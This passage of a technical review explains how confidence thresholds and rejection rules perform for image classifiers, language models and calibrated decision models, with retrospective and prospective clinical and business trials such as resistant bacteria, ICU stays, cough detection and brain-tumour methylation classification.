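| Convolutional | 64-bit | 0% | 5.62 | 93.7% |
| Transformer | 32-bit | 81.8% | 3.48 | 85.9% |
| Transformer | 64-bit | 1.9% | 0.95 | 94.9% |

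For the transformer, the change in precision made more difference than most choices between scores. A paper that compared a new score with 32-bit confidence from such a network could report an improvement that was due to rounding error. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them by a temperature before applying the softmax.

Rounding hardly affects a system with a threshold of 0.9, since 0.9999999 and 1 are both well above it. But if a system should accept only the most confident half of its predictions and most of them tie at exactly 1, it has to choose among the tied ones at random. Jaeger and colleagues also found that two public programs for computing the AURC handled ties badly. One put tied predictions in an arbitrary order, and the other let the risk drop to zero at the end of the curve.

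### A wider comparison of methods

FD-Shifts contains only images. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 44 data sets, 24 of them tables of the kind banks and hospitals keep. They used separate calibration data to set each method's threshold for a target coverage between 70% and 99%, then measured error rates on 100 random resamplings of the test data.

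An ensemble that averages the confidence of several networks ranked first at every coverage shown. But 8 to 14 methods were statistically tied at the top, so Pugnana and colleagues advise caution about claims that any one method is superior. Plain confidence from a single network had the second-lowest average error.

Relative error, used to compare tasks of different difficulty, is a method's error rate divided by the error rate of always guessing the most common class. On data sets with more than two classes, the ensemble's relative error fell from 0.18 at 99% coverage to 0.12 at 70%. One method, which trains a separate model to predict the classifier's loss, had a relative error of 0.26 at both, so raising its rejection rate from 1% to 30% did not lower its relative error.

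On seven of the benchmark's data sets, one of two classes was rare, and most methods mainly rejected that class. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods reduced the rare class's share among accepted inputs to less than half its original share. If 10% of patients have a disease, such a system accepts a group in which fewer than 5% do. Overall error rates hide this problem, and the system's selective risk may look excellent because it answers mostly the easy healthy cases. Two methods designed to protect the rare class kept its share almost unchanged.

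Pugnana and colleagues then tested image classifiers on pictures of random pixels, which a sensible rule should always reject. No method did so for all 20 image data sets. The best method, the entropy of an ensemble, accepted an average of 15% of the noise pictures when its threshold was set to accept 70% of familiar images, and 46% when it was set to accept 99%. The ensemble's averaged confidence accepted 22% and 70% at the same settings. With one data set of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all the noise. One of the two exceptions was the loss-predicting method that had gained nothing on familiar data, so rejecting noise is weak evidence that a method finds ordinary errors.

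### How far a score is from ideal

Rabanser and Papernot compare a rule with an ideal selector, which accepts every right prediction before any wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share a of inputs, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is

$$\text{ideal accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

The gap is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy among accepted inputs. For the prostate network, Hao and colleagues' rule reached 94.6%. An ideal selector would have reached 98.1% at the same coverage, so the gap is 3.5 points. Random rejection would have left accuracy at about 79%. The published table for the retinopathy network doesn't give the accuracy without rejection, so the gap can't be calculated from it.

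Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms, each with its own cause.

| Cause | Example | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous inputs and noisy labels | A digit that could be a 4 or a 9 | Repeated labels, where the labels are at fault |
| A model too simple for the task | A straight boundary where a curve is needed | A larger model |
| Poor ranking | A confident error above a hesitant right answer | Ensembles, or scores that use the network's features |
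| Chance in a small sample | A test on 100 images | More validation data |
| Imperfect training, or changed data | Scans from a new hospital | Adapting or reweighting for the new source |

Because of the first cause, even a perfect model can't always close the gap.

Experiments tested the causes one at a time. Adding noise to artificial data widened the gap, and so did replacing a flexible model with a simple one. In tests of three network sizes on CIFAR-100, ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most, while temperature scaling hardly changed it. The causes affect each other, since a larger model is often better at ranking its errors too, so the gap can't be divided into a definite share for each cause.

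The gap also widened as corruption got stronger, and on tissue slides from a hospital not included in training. The ideal accuracy already accounts for the additional errors, so a wider gap means that rejection became less effective. In FD-Shifts, the AUROC for detecting errors also fell, from 93.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 86.5% on corrupted ones. The rejection rate can therefore rise with corruption, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' tests, even while the rule becomes less able to separate wrong predictions from correct ones.

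Rabanser and Papernot also describe how to test whether a better ranking is possible. The developer trains a second model to predict, from the classifier's internal features, whether each prediction is right. If the second model identifies errors better than the confidence score does, the features contain information that the score doesn't reflect. If it doesn't, the ranking is probably close to the best the classifier allows.

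### What a report should contain

For the retinopathy network, the accuracy without rejection would have been enough to show whether rejection beat chance. A report that presents rejection as a safety measure on unfamiliar inputs needs more, but most of it comes from counts that the researchers already have:

- **The score and the threshold.** This includes the formula for the score, the value of τ, the reason for choosing it, and the data used to choose it. Those data should not include the test set.
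- **All four counts at that threshold**, right and wrong among both accepted and rejected inputs. Accuracy without rejection, the rejection rate and selective risk all follow from them. Where some errors do more harm than others or some classes are rare, the counts should be broken down by class.
- **Separate counts for each kind of input**: clean data, each type and strength of corruption, and unseen classes, all with the τ chosen on familiar data. The number of inputs of each kind belongs here too, since the mix alone can move an AURC from 198 to 429.
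- **A risk–coverage curve with a baseline.** The baseline is plain confidence, computed in 64 bits and compared at the same coverage. If the report sums up the curve in one number, it should give the AUGRC or AURC together with the accuracy.
- **The number of independent cases and training runs.** The prostate results cover 2,303 slices but only 410 patients, and slices from one patient tend to be right or wrong together.

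## Tests of thresholds on language models

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its output has no single class probability to compare with the threshold τ. Developers first have to construct a confidence score, and different methods can give the same answer different scores, such as 0.7 and 0.95.

### Where the confidence comes from

The most direct source is the probability of the answer's own tokens. At each step the model computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary, and the probability of an answer s with L tokens to a question x is the product over the steps:

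$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(s_l \mid s_{<l}, x)$$

Multiplying the token probabilities in an answer gives 0.68 for three tokens at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, and 0.60 for ten tokens at 0.95 each. A threshold on this product therefore rejects long answers more readily than short ones. It also penalizes answers that can be worded in many ways, because the model splits the probability between wordings such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris".

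When a model classifies by writing a one-token label, length no longer affects its confidence, but the choice of which tokens to include in the calculation does. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.6, "no" has 0.2 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.2. The confidence in "yes" is 0.6 over the whole vocabulary and 0.75 over the two permitted labels, so a threshold of 0.7 rejects the answer in the first case and accepts it in the second.

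A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, asks each model, after it has answered, how likely its answer is to be correct. The model generates this number as text and may use only a few values. If a model only writes 80%, 90% or 95%, thresholds of 0.81 and 0.9 reject the same answers.

A third source of confidence scores is agreement among repeated answers. If a developer samples ten answers to one question, and seven mean one thing, two another and one a third, the agreement is 0.7 and the entropy over the three meanings is 0.80. This is called semantic entropy, and it counts different wordings of the same answer as agreement. It requires many times the computation of a single answer, and a model that makes the same mistake all ten times still gets an agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0.

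Developers can train a language model to give a calibrated confidence estimate with each answer. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes one such method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards.

The same threshold can accept or reject an answer depending on which of these scores it is applied to. If an answer has a token probability of 0.68, a stated confidence of 95% and an agreement of 0.7, τ = 0.8 would accept it only on its stated confidence. A fair comparison needs a separate τ for each score, set so that the system declines the same share of familiar questions, as with classifiers at different temperatures.

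Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, compared several uncertainty scores on Llama 2, an older family of open models, and also counted hedging words such as "perhaps". The table shows how often a right answer to a trivia question was scored as less uncertain than a wrong one, before and after the developers trained the model on human feedback.

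| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 78% | 85% |
| Entropy over sampled answers, ignoring meaning | 76% | 82% |
| Token probability of the answer | 61% | 80% |
| Hedging words | 56% | 51% |

Training on human feedback made the models notably more confident and their answers less varied, but the first three scores still ranked errors well. With a threshold chosen before that training, a model would decline fewer questions afterwards, but this lower rejection rate would not mean that the ranking had got worse. On grade-school mathematics problems, all four scores were close to chance.

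### What a wrong answer should cost

A language model can also decline by itself, by writing "I don't know". Most benchmarks discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess has a better expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

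$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when p is above t. (It is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of c = 1 − t.)

| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.6 | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, the expected score for answering would already be positive once p exceeded two thirds.

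*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale in tests with short factual questions. A right answer scores 1 − τ and a wrong one loses τ, so an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − τ. The break-even point is the same, but the scale matters when a researcher averages results over several thresholds. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points on the earlier scale and 0.9 on this one, so the highest threshold can dominate the average on the earlier scale. The paper uses the rule both to train models and to compare them with external confidence filters. It cautions that the rule gives a model an incentive to decline but no information about how likely it is to be right.

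The rule also helps judge a confidence filter. In their trivia test, Tomani and colleagues rejected the answers with the highest semantic entropy. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Questions declined | Accuracy on the rest | Share of errors declined | Share of right answers declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 86.0% | 15% | 3% |
| 25% | 92.6% | 64% | 18% |

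The filter was much better than chance, but about 54% of the answers in the most uncertain 5% were right, as were about 61% of those in the next 20%. Declining either group lowers the total score if a wrong answer loses 1 point (t = 0.5) and raises it if a wrong answer loses 3 points (t = 0.75).

### Whether models follow a threshold

When a model declines on its own, the developer can't see what threshold it uses, or whether it uses one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests this by expressing the same target threshold in several ways. Some prompts deduct 3 points for a wrong answer. Another deducts nothing but gives 0.75 points for "I don't know". Both scoring rules imply t = 0.75, so a model that applied the target would decline the same questions under either one.

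Another prompt gives the model a candidate answer and the probability that it is correct, then asks whether to give the answer or abstain. At a threshold of t = 0.75, the model should answer when the probability is 80% and abstain when it is 70%. It doesn't have to estimate the probability itself, so poor self-knowledge can't explain a failure here.

These prompts test the distinction in the paper's title, between declining some questions and following a threshold. A model that declines 30% of questions whether the target is 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 is not following the threshold, even if it mostly declines questions it would have answered incorrectly. A developer could not make such a model safer by raising the target.

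Models can still use confidence without being told a target. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* addresses this case: the 2026 study put the same 1,000 questions to models in two phases and let them abstain freely in the second. It then modelled the probability of abstaining as

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 C + b_2 D)}}$$

where C is the model's confidence and D is the difficulty of the question. Confidence predicted abstention with difficulty taken into account. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer and abstain.

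This kind of threshold is soft. Suppose the bracket in the exponent equals 10 × (0.6 − C) at some fixed difficulty. The implicit threshold is 0.6, but the model abstains on 27% of questions at a confidence of 0.7 and on 5% at 0.9. If the factor were 50 instead of 10, it would abstain on fewer than 1% at 0.7. Two models can therefore have the same implicit threshold but differ greatly in how consistently they follow it.

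*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial products that look up documents before they answer, and includes questions that probe gaps in those documents. It deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, so answering breaks even at a 0.8 probability of being right. To see the reason for a penalty, suppose one product answers every question and is right 85% of the time, while another declines 20% of questions, gets 78% right and gets 2% wrong. The first is more accurate, but with the penalty it scores 0.85 − 4 × 0.15 = 0.25 and the second scores 0.70.

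The products are not told about the penalty, so the test measures how they behave as sold. A product whose developer aimed for a threshold of 0.6 would lose points even if it followed that threshold perfectly.

### Questions that should not get a direct answer

A language model may have no good answer to a question for several reasons. The answer may be unknown to anyone, or the question may rest on a false premise, such as a request for a fictional character's social security number. The question may be underspecified, like "How long is the flight?", which becomes answerable once the user names the cities. Some questions have an answer that the model never learned. When no answer exists, every direct answer is wrong, just as every label a classifier can choose is wrong for an input from a class missing from its training data.

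*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites two large evaluations, one of them AbstentionBench, as showing that current language models abstain poorly across many kinds of unanswerable question. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), which asks why models answer when they should abstain, lists an "FC rate" (apparently for false commitment) for ten open models. At the lowest setting of the parameter the paper varies, the rate ranged from 12.7% to 43.3%. The larger model had the lower rate in four of the five families. In the fifth, Ministral, the rate was 25.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 38.0% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

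A score that detects wrong answers may fail to detect unanswerable questions. Tomani and colleagues found the reverse for hedging words, which were nearly useless for finding wrong answers to answerable questions but effective for identifying questions with no answer. A threshold on hedging identified about half of the unanswerable questions. A system that declined those and answered the rest would have a rejection rate and an error rate of about 50% each on unanswerable questions.

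Luo and colleagues measure abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. As with any measure of the share of errors caught, readers also need to know what share of answerable questions the model declines to answer.

They also showed that training can easily change this rate. In four open models, they kept the instructions in 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples but replaced the responses with statements that the model could not answer. This raised recall, while replacing the responses with direct answers lowered it. They chose these examples using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a given behaviour. Rewriting the chosen examples had a much larger effect than rewriting random ones, but deleting them or giving them more weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

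Further analysis indicated that the changes were mostly limited to the intended behaviour, so the models had not become generally reluctant to answer. However, a model may decline more often after training only because it has learned to imitate responses that decline.

### Refusing a harmful request

A model may refuse to explain how to make a weapon even if it could describe every step correctly. Such a refusal depends on the harm the answer could do, not on the model's chance of being right. Uncertainty also differs from refusal, because an unsure model can still answer, with or without hedging.

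Tests have to count refusals of harmful requests separately from other refusals. Suppose a system declines 120 of 1,000 requests, 80 of them because they are harmful. Only the other 40 can be evidence that it detects its own errors, so the overall rejection rate of 12% would overstate that evidence threefold. If a new safety policy led to 50 more refusals, the rate would rise to 17% without the system getting any better at detecting its errors.

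Uncertainty scores can help catch unsafe answers. Tomani and colleagues could filter out 70% to 99% of unsafe responses from models trained with human feedback, using scores based on the models' output probabilities. A plausible explanation is that the training had made the models assign low probabilities to harmful replies, even when a specially written prompt drew them out. The result does not show that the unsafe replies were factually wrong.

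### Models that return a decision with a probability

In the autumn of 2026, several companies released models that return a choice and its probability instead of text. These general-purpose models work like classifiers, except that the developer can change the list of classes with every request.

Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, announced Jev, the first model from his company, TypeSafe AI. The company trained Jev with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, a developer sends Jev material to judge, along with questions that ask it to choose from a list, give a score on a rubric, or estimate whether a statement is true. For the first two types of question, Jev returns a probability for each option and a separate "confidence". For the third, it returns a single number between 0 and 1.

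In October, Microsoft followed with a model that scores a fixed set of options in a single pass and returns a calibrated probability for each (Srivastava, 2026, *Microsoft-Decision-1*). Microsoft built it by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. It had the highest accuracy in Microsoft's comparison on 36 benchmarks with nearly 150,000 questions, and was 35 times faster than GPT-6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI. Microsoft introduced a successor, Decision-1.1, on November 18 (Microsoft, 2026).

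These probabilities are meant to be used with thresholds. 鲍 (Bao) notes in *速度是GPT-6 Sol的35倍！*, a report on Decision-1, that a program can act on a decision when the probability is high, and retry or pass the case to a person when it is low. In Microsoft's tests, eight kinds of change to a request altered 1.3% of the model's decisions on average, and rewording the options or reversing their order altered none.

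A developer has to check which returned number the threshold applies to. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, reproduces an example from TypeSafe in which a customer can't connect a payment account and Jev chooses the team to handle the message. The probabilities are 0.840 for technical support, 0.159 for billing and 0.001 for sales, but the "confidence" is 0.596. A threshold of 0.8 would accept the decision if applied to the highest probability but reject it if applied to the confidence. Dividing the entropy of the three probabilities by its maximum, ln 3, and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.594, so the confidence value may be an entropy score of this type.

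Almeida writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate, since it generates no text. Jev can only return options from its list, but it can pick the wrong one. If no option fits, every choice is wrong unless the developer has included one such as "none of these".

Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, had Jev sort public customer messages into 77 categories. Answers with a probability of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. The probabilities separated safe answers from doubtful ones, but a developer who set τ = 0.6 to keep only answers more likely right than wrong would have accepted the 0.6 to 0.7 group, which was mostly wrong. Fitting a single temperature on 50 labelled messages reduced the calibration error by a third.

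Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no such model can be calibrated for every user, because companies that send the same message get the same probability even if their data differ. Suppose Jev gives a message a 70% chance of being spam, and this is accurate for a company where half of all messages are spam. At a second company, only a tenth of messages are spam, but spam and ordinary messages otherwise look the same as at the first. The odds of spam there are 7 to 27 instead of 7 to 3, so the true chance is 21%. Molas recommends treating the outputs as scores and recalibrating them on one's own labelled examples. In this two-class case, the messages rank in the same order at both companies, so a new threshold would be enough.

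Recalibration on ordinary data may not protect a system that reads untrusted material. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four decision models, including two versions of Jev. They found that good calibration on clean web pages did not persist when pages contained misleading text, and that raising the threshold did not reliably remove the errors.

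## Field trials and systems in use

Laboratories, hospitals and firms have tried rejection thresholds on their own data, in tests that differ in how closely they resemble real use. In a retrospective test, researchers apply a threshold to stored cases with known answers. In a prospective test, they fix the model first and collect the cases afterwards. In routine use, the predictions affect patients or invoices, and people may never check the predictions the system accepts.

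### A prospective test on resistant bacteria

Some strains of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* resist methicillin and related antibiotics. Hospital laboratories can identify the species quickly with a mass spectrometer, but testing a strain for resistance takes about another day of culture. In *Application of machine learning with MALDI-TOF MS for rapid differentiation*, Lin, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict resistance from the same spectrum. They used 24,487 samples from two Hong Kong hospitals, froze the models, and tested them on 2,975 samples collected from June to September 2024.

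A combination of two models classified 93.8% of the new samples correctly. When it rejected the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence, it was right on 97.8% of the rest. The rejected predictions included, by calculation, about 132 of its 185 errors and about 463 correct predictions. The laboratory also ran the standard resistance test on every sample, so Lin and colleagues could count the errors among the accepted predictions. They read the 20% figure off a curve for the new samples, so the trial tested frozen models but did not test a threshold fixed in advance.

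Lin and colleagues also ran a retrospective test on 1,000 stored samples from a hospital in Taiwan. Accuracy was only 69.5% to 72.3%, depending on the model, and the combined model labelled about half of the resistant strains as treatable with methicillin. Rejecting low-confidence predictions raised accuracy, but without the steep early gain seen in the Hong Kong test. In one of the parts of the spectrum the models relied on most, the missed strains looked no different from non-resistant ones. They recommend using such models only in the region where the training data was collected.

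### Certified thresholds in intensive care

*Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (Yu, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) is a retrospective study that used intensive-care records to predict which patients would stay longer than 72 hours. Its main model was wrong about 222 of 1,000 test patients. The default rejection rule accepted 765 predictions, including most of the errors (141 of 222). The error rate was 34.5% among rejected predictions and 18.4% among accepted ones, so the rule did better than chance. The rule combined confidence with scores for the quality of the model's explanations and their agreement with guidelines, but confidence alone led to the same decision for 99.4% of patients.

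Yu and colleagues then used the binomial bound to set thresholds with a certified limit on selective risk. With a limit of 10%, models that predicted death in hospital could accept 86% to 97% of predictions. The main length-of-stay model accepted only 15% on average, even with a limit of 20%. In half of the random data splits, no threshold met the limit, so the system had to reject every prediction.

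Much of this contrast comes from the difference in difficulty between the two tasks before any rejection. About 11% of patients in the main data set died, and the three mortality models trained and tested on it had calculated error rates of 9% to 10% without a threshold. In a second data set, from about 200 hospitals, 9.2% of patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have met the 10% limit. High coverage on the mortality task is therefore weak evidence that the models' confidence separated correct predictions from wrong ones. The length-of-stay model needed a larger reduction in error, from 22.2%, and had only 500 calibration patients per split. Yu and colleagues expect larger calibration samples to allow more coverage.

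One length-of-stay model ranked patients barely better than chance, but the default rule accepted 86.5% of its predictions, and about a quarter of those were wrong. Certification exposed the problem because no threshold on that model met any of the limits tested.

### Invoices and bladder images

Basware, a Finnish software company, uses six image models to find information on PDF invoices. Its system processes an invoice automatically if its confidence in five fields, such as the invoice number and the total, is high enough, and staff inspect the rest. The existing confidence score depended mainly on how many of the six models agreed, so it could take only a few values. In *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen (2023) trained an additional model to estimate from the six models' outputs whether all five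 fields were right.

In a retrospective test on about 24,000 real invoices, the new score ranked a correctly read invoice above a misread one 91.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the old score. With the threshold set to meet the company's usual accuracy target, the share of invoices processed automatically would rise from 65.6% to 73.2%. Staff would inspect about 22% fewer invoices, with no increase in the error rate.

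These figures are a projection from stored data, and the test covered only single-page invoices with a known layout.

*Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* (Prat, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds using penalties instead of an accuracy target. The study retrospectively tested OpenAI's GPT-5 models on public images of the inside of the bladder from 23 patients. It assigned a penalty of 2 to a missed cancer, 1 to a false alarm and 0.15 to a rejection, then searched for the thresholds with the lowest total penalty. For GPT-5 with the study's best prompt, the resulting rule was to accept "malignant" when the probability of malignancy was 85% or more and "benign" when it was 5% or less. If the model's probabilities were correct, Chow's rule would put these thresholds at 85% and 7.5%.

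On ordinary white-light images, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 86.7% on all of them to 98.1% on the 62% it accepted. For the smallest model, GPT-5-Nano, the policy with the lowest penalty was to reject every image. The GPT-5 figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the 1,433 test images seem to include the 287 that Prat and colleagues used to choose the thresholds.

### How rejection can lower accuracy

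In a retrospective test by Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SECURE-AI*, a cough detector was less accurate on the recordings it accepted than on the full set. The detector decides whether a recording contains a cough, and it was right on 78.2% of 12,161 recordings that volunteers had made on their own devices. Solkhan and colleagues ran it 20 times per recording with Monte Carlo dropout and rejected the half with the highest predictive entropy. Accuracy on the accepted half was 60.4%.

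If the whole set is 78.2% right and the accepted half is 60.4% right, the rejected half must be 96% right. The rule rejected about 9% of the errors and 61% of the correct predictions. With e, s and f as before (the error rate without rejection, the share of errors rejected and the share of correct predictions rejected),

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{e(1-s)}{e(1-s) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

The selective risk is higher than e whenever s is smaller than f. For the cough detector, e is 21.8%, and the formula gives a selective risk of 39.6%. This could not happen with true probabilities, because the inputs with the lowest confidence would also be the most likely to be misclassified.

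Here the order was reversed, with an average entropy of 0.451 for wrong predictions and 0.571 for correct ones. In a two-class problem, those entropies correspond to confidences of about 83% and 74%. By calculation, about 82% of the errors were false alarms, in which the detector labelled another sound as a cough. One of the researchers listened to 186 false alarms and found that 61% were speech, often people saying letters or counting. Solkhan and colleagues explain that the 20 runs tended to agree on such errors, which therefore had low entropy.

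The detector's decision rule may have contributed. It labelled a recording a cough only if the probability was at least 0.7, but entropy is highest at 0.5, so a recording with a cough probability of 0.5 was among the first to be rejected even though it was well below the cutoff.

Rejection helped after recalibration. Solkhan and colleagues fitted a temperature of 8.57, moved the decision boundary to 0.54, and used the resulting confidence as the score instead of dropout entropy. Accuracy on the most confident half was then more than 11 percentage points above the baseline. Temperature scaling can't account for this gain by itself, because it can't reorder inputs by confidence when there are only two classes. The published results don't separate the effects of the new boundary and the new score.

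They also tried a score based on how far a recording's internal features lie from those of known coughs. It separated real coughs from false alarms well, with an AUROC of 86%, but the chosen threshold worked poorly on the test recordings. The F1 score, which combines the share of coughs found with the share of detections that are correct, fell from 82% on the recordings used to choose the threshold to 34% on the test recordings.

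Solkhan and colleagues measured distance from the correctly detected coughs in the first set, then chose the threshold on that same set. Those coughs were closer to the reference than new coughs could be expected to be, so the threshold rejected most of the new ones. Both sets came from the same collection, which rules out a new source as the cause. A third set of recordings, used only to choose the threshold, would have avoided the problem.

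### Errors on samples that look familiar

A distance score can also fail because the classifier's errors occur on ordinary inputs. In *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures*, Legrand, Mimoun and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that predicts a mutation in leukaemia patients from flow cytometry, which measures thousands of individual cells in each sample. They trained it on 172 patients treated in Bordeaux in 2019 and 2020, and rejected any sample whose cells differed too much from the training data. The retrospective test included 242 patients whose samples had been prepared with different reagents, and 156 patients from 2013 to 2018 whose samples had been prepared in the same way as the training data.

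On samples with different reagents, the rule kept about 60% of the correct predictions and only about 20% of the errors. On the earlier samples, it kept more than 95% of both. The classifier misclassified about 16% of the earlier patients, but their samples resembled the training data, so distance did not help identify the errors. The low rejection rate on the earlier samples correctly indicated that they were familiar, but it was not evidence that the predictions were right.

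Legrand and colleagues chose the threshold using a fifth of the test patients, so they needed labels from the new sources. They regard distance as one part of a rejection rule that should also use quality checks and the classifier's confidence.

The table compares the tests with enough published data to calculate what the rule rejected. All but the Hong Kong test were retrospective. The figures for different reagents are approximate.

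| Test | Rejection rate | Errors rejected | Right predictions rejected | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant bacteria, Hong Kong | 20% | 71% | 17% | 93.8% → 97.8% |
| Length of stay, default rule | 23.5% | 36% | 20% | 77.8% → 81.6% |
| Bladder images, GPT-5 | 38% | 91% | 30% | 86.7% → 98.1% |
| Leukaemia, different reagents | 48% | 80% | 40% | 79% → 92% |
| Leukaemia, earlier samples | Under 5% | Under 5% | Under 5% | 84% → about 84% |
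| Coughs, dropout entropy | 50% | 9% | 61% | 78.2% → 60.4% |

The cough detector and the leukaemia classifier with different reagents both rejected about half their inputs, with opposite effects on accuracy.

### A fixed cut-off for brain tumours

A classifier for tumours of the brain and spinal cord has been in routine use with a fixed cut-off for much longer. It works from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on DNA that partly reflects the type of cell a tumour grew from. Capper, Stichel and colleagues introduced it into routine diagnosis in Heidelberg in 2015 and describe its use there in *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (2018). The version they describe gives each tumour a score for each of 91 classes, and the scores add up to 1.

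Capper and colleagues set the default threshold at 0.9, midway between two other cut-offs. On the reference tumours, 0.84 gave the best balance between missed and false matches, and 0.96 gave the fewest false matches.

They also found a way to avoid some rejections by giving a less specific answer. In their example, a tumour scores 0.6, 0.2, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 for six related types of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. No single type reaches 0.9, but the scores add up to 0.93, so the system can accept "glioblastoma" as the diagnosis.

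Laboratories usually call a result "no match" when every class scores below 0.3. Drexler, Brembach and colleagues (2024), in *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, counted these results among 1,481 patients in routine care in Hamburg. *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours* reports a prospective study of children, and *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches* (2026) covers needle biopsies, which yield very little tissue. All three studies used the same version of the classifier.

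| Samples | Number | 0.84 or higher | 0.3 to 0.84 | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, routine use | 1,481 | 82.5% | 12.9% | 4.6% |
| Children, prospective | 240 | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| Needle biopsies | 232 | 61.6% | 28.9% | 9.5% |

The share of needle biopsies that scored below 0.84 was more than twice the share in Hamburg. Capper and colleagues note that samples with few tumour cells score lower because normal tissue dilutes the signal.

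The rejection rate also depends on how specific the answer has to be. In *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors* (2026), lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.84 raised the share of accepted results from 79% to 84% for broad groups of tumours and from 59% to 68% for the most specific classes. Which samples are counted also affects the rate. *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool* (2025) reports an acceptance rate of 82.8% for childhood tumours in a middle-income country, which excludes 19 samples that the classifier labelled as normal control tissue. Counting those 19 as unsuccessful would lower the rate to 74%.

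Some rejected tumours belonged to classes missing from the classifier's training data. By October 2024, laboratories around the world had analysed more than 160,000 tumour profiles on the classifier's website, and many matched none of its 91 classes. *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers looked for clusters among these samples and confirmed new tumour types with other tests. The current version of the classifier distinguishes 184 subclasses.

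Most rejected tumours still got no confident answer from the version with added classes. When Drexler and colleagues ran their 69 "no match" tumours through it, 46 got a class with a score of at least 0.3, but only six reached 0.84.

### Delays and unequal rejection

In Hamburg, the median time from surgery to a treatment decision was 17 days for patients with a "no match" result and 9 days for patients with a score between 0.3 and 0.84. Specialists also discussed the "no match" cases at more tumour boards, the meetings where they agree on a treatment.

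Among patients whose tumours looked like glioblastoma under the microscope, further treatment began after a median of 38.5 days for those with no match, 28 days for those with a score between 0.3 and 0.84, and 29 days for those with a higher score. Treatment therefore started later only for patients with no match, not for those whose score merely fell below the threshold.

The 22 glioblastoma patients with no match also died sooner, with a median survival of 12 months, compared with 18 months for the middle group and 16 months for the highest-scoring group. This does not show that rejection shortened their lives, because the group was small and may have had a worse outlook whatever the classifier's output. Five of their samples came from repeat operations after earlier treatment, and their tumours less often had the genetic changes typical of glioblastoma. Drexler and colleagues still advise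 doctors to plan treatment early when the tissue looks like glioblastoma under the microscope, without waiting for a definite result from the classifier.

Rejection affected some kinds of patient more than others. Patients with no match were younger than those with a score between 0.3 and 0.84, and more of their samples came from tumours that had returned after radiotherapy. Drexler and colleagues suggest that radiation changes the tissue in ways that make it harder to classify. The age comparison covered only patients below 0.84, so it doesn't give a rejection rate for each age group. In the prospective study of children, 22% of tumours scored below 0.84, compared with 17.5% in Hamburg, but the two studies covered different hospitals and mixes of tumours.

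An overall selective risk can hide such differences, as with the rare classes in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues. Patients whose predictions are rejected experience most of the delay.

### What people do with rejected cases

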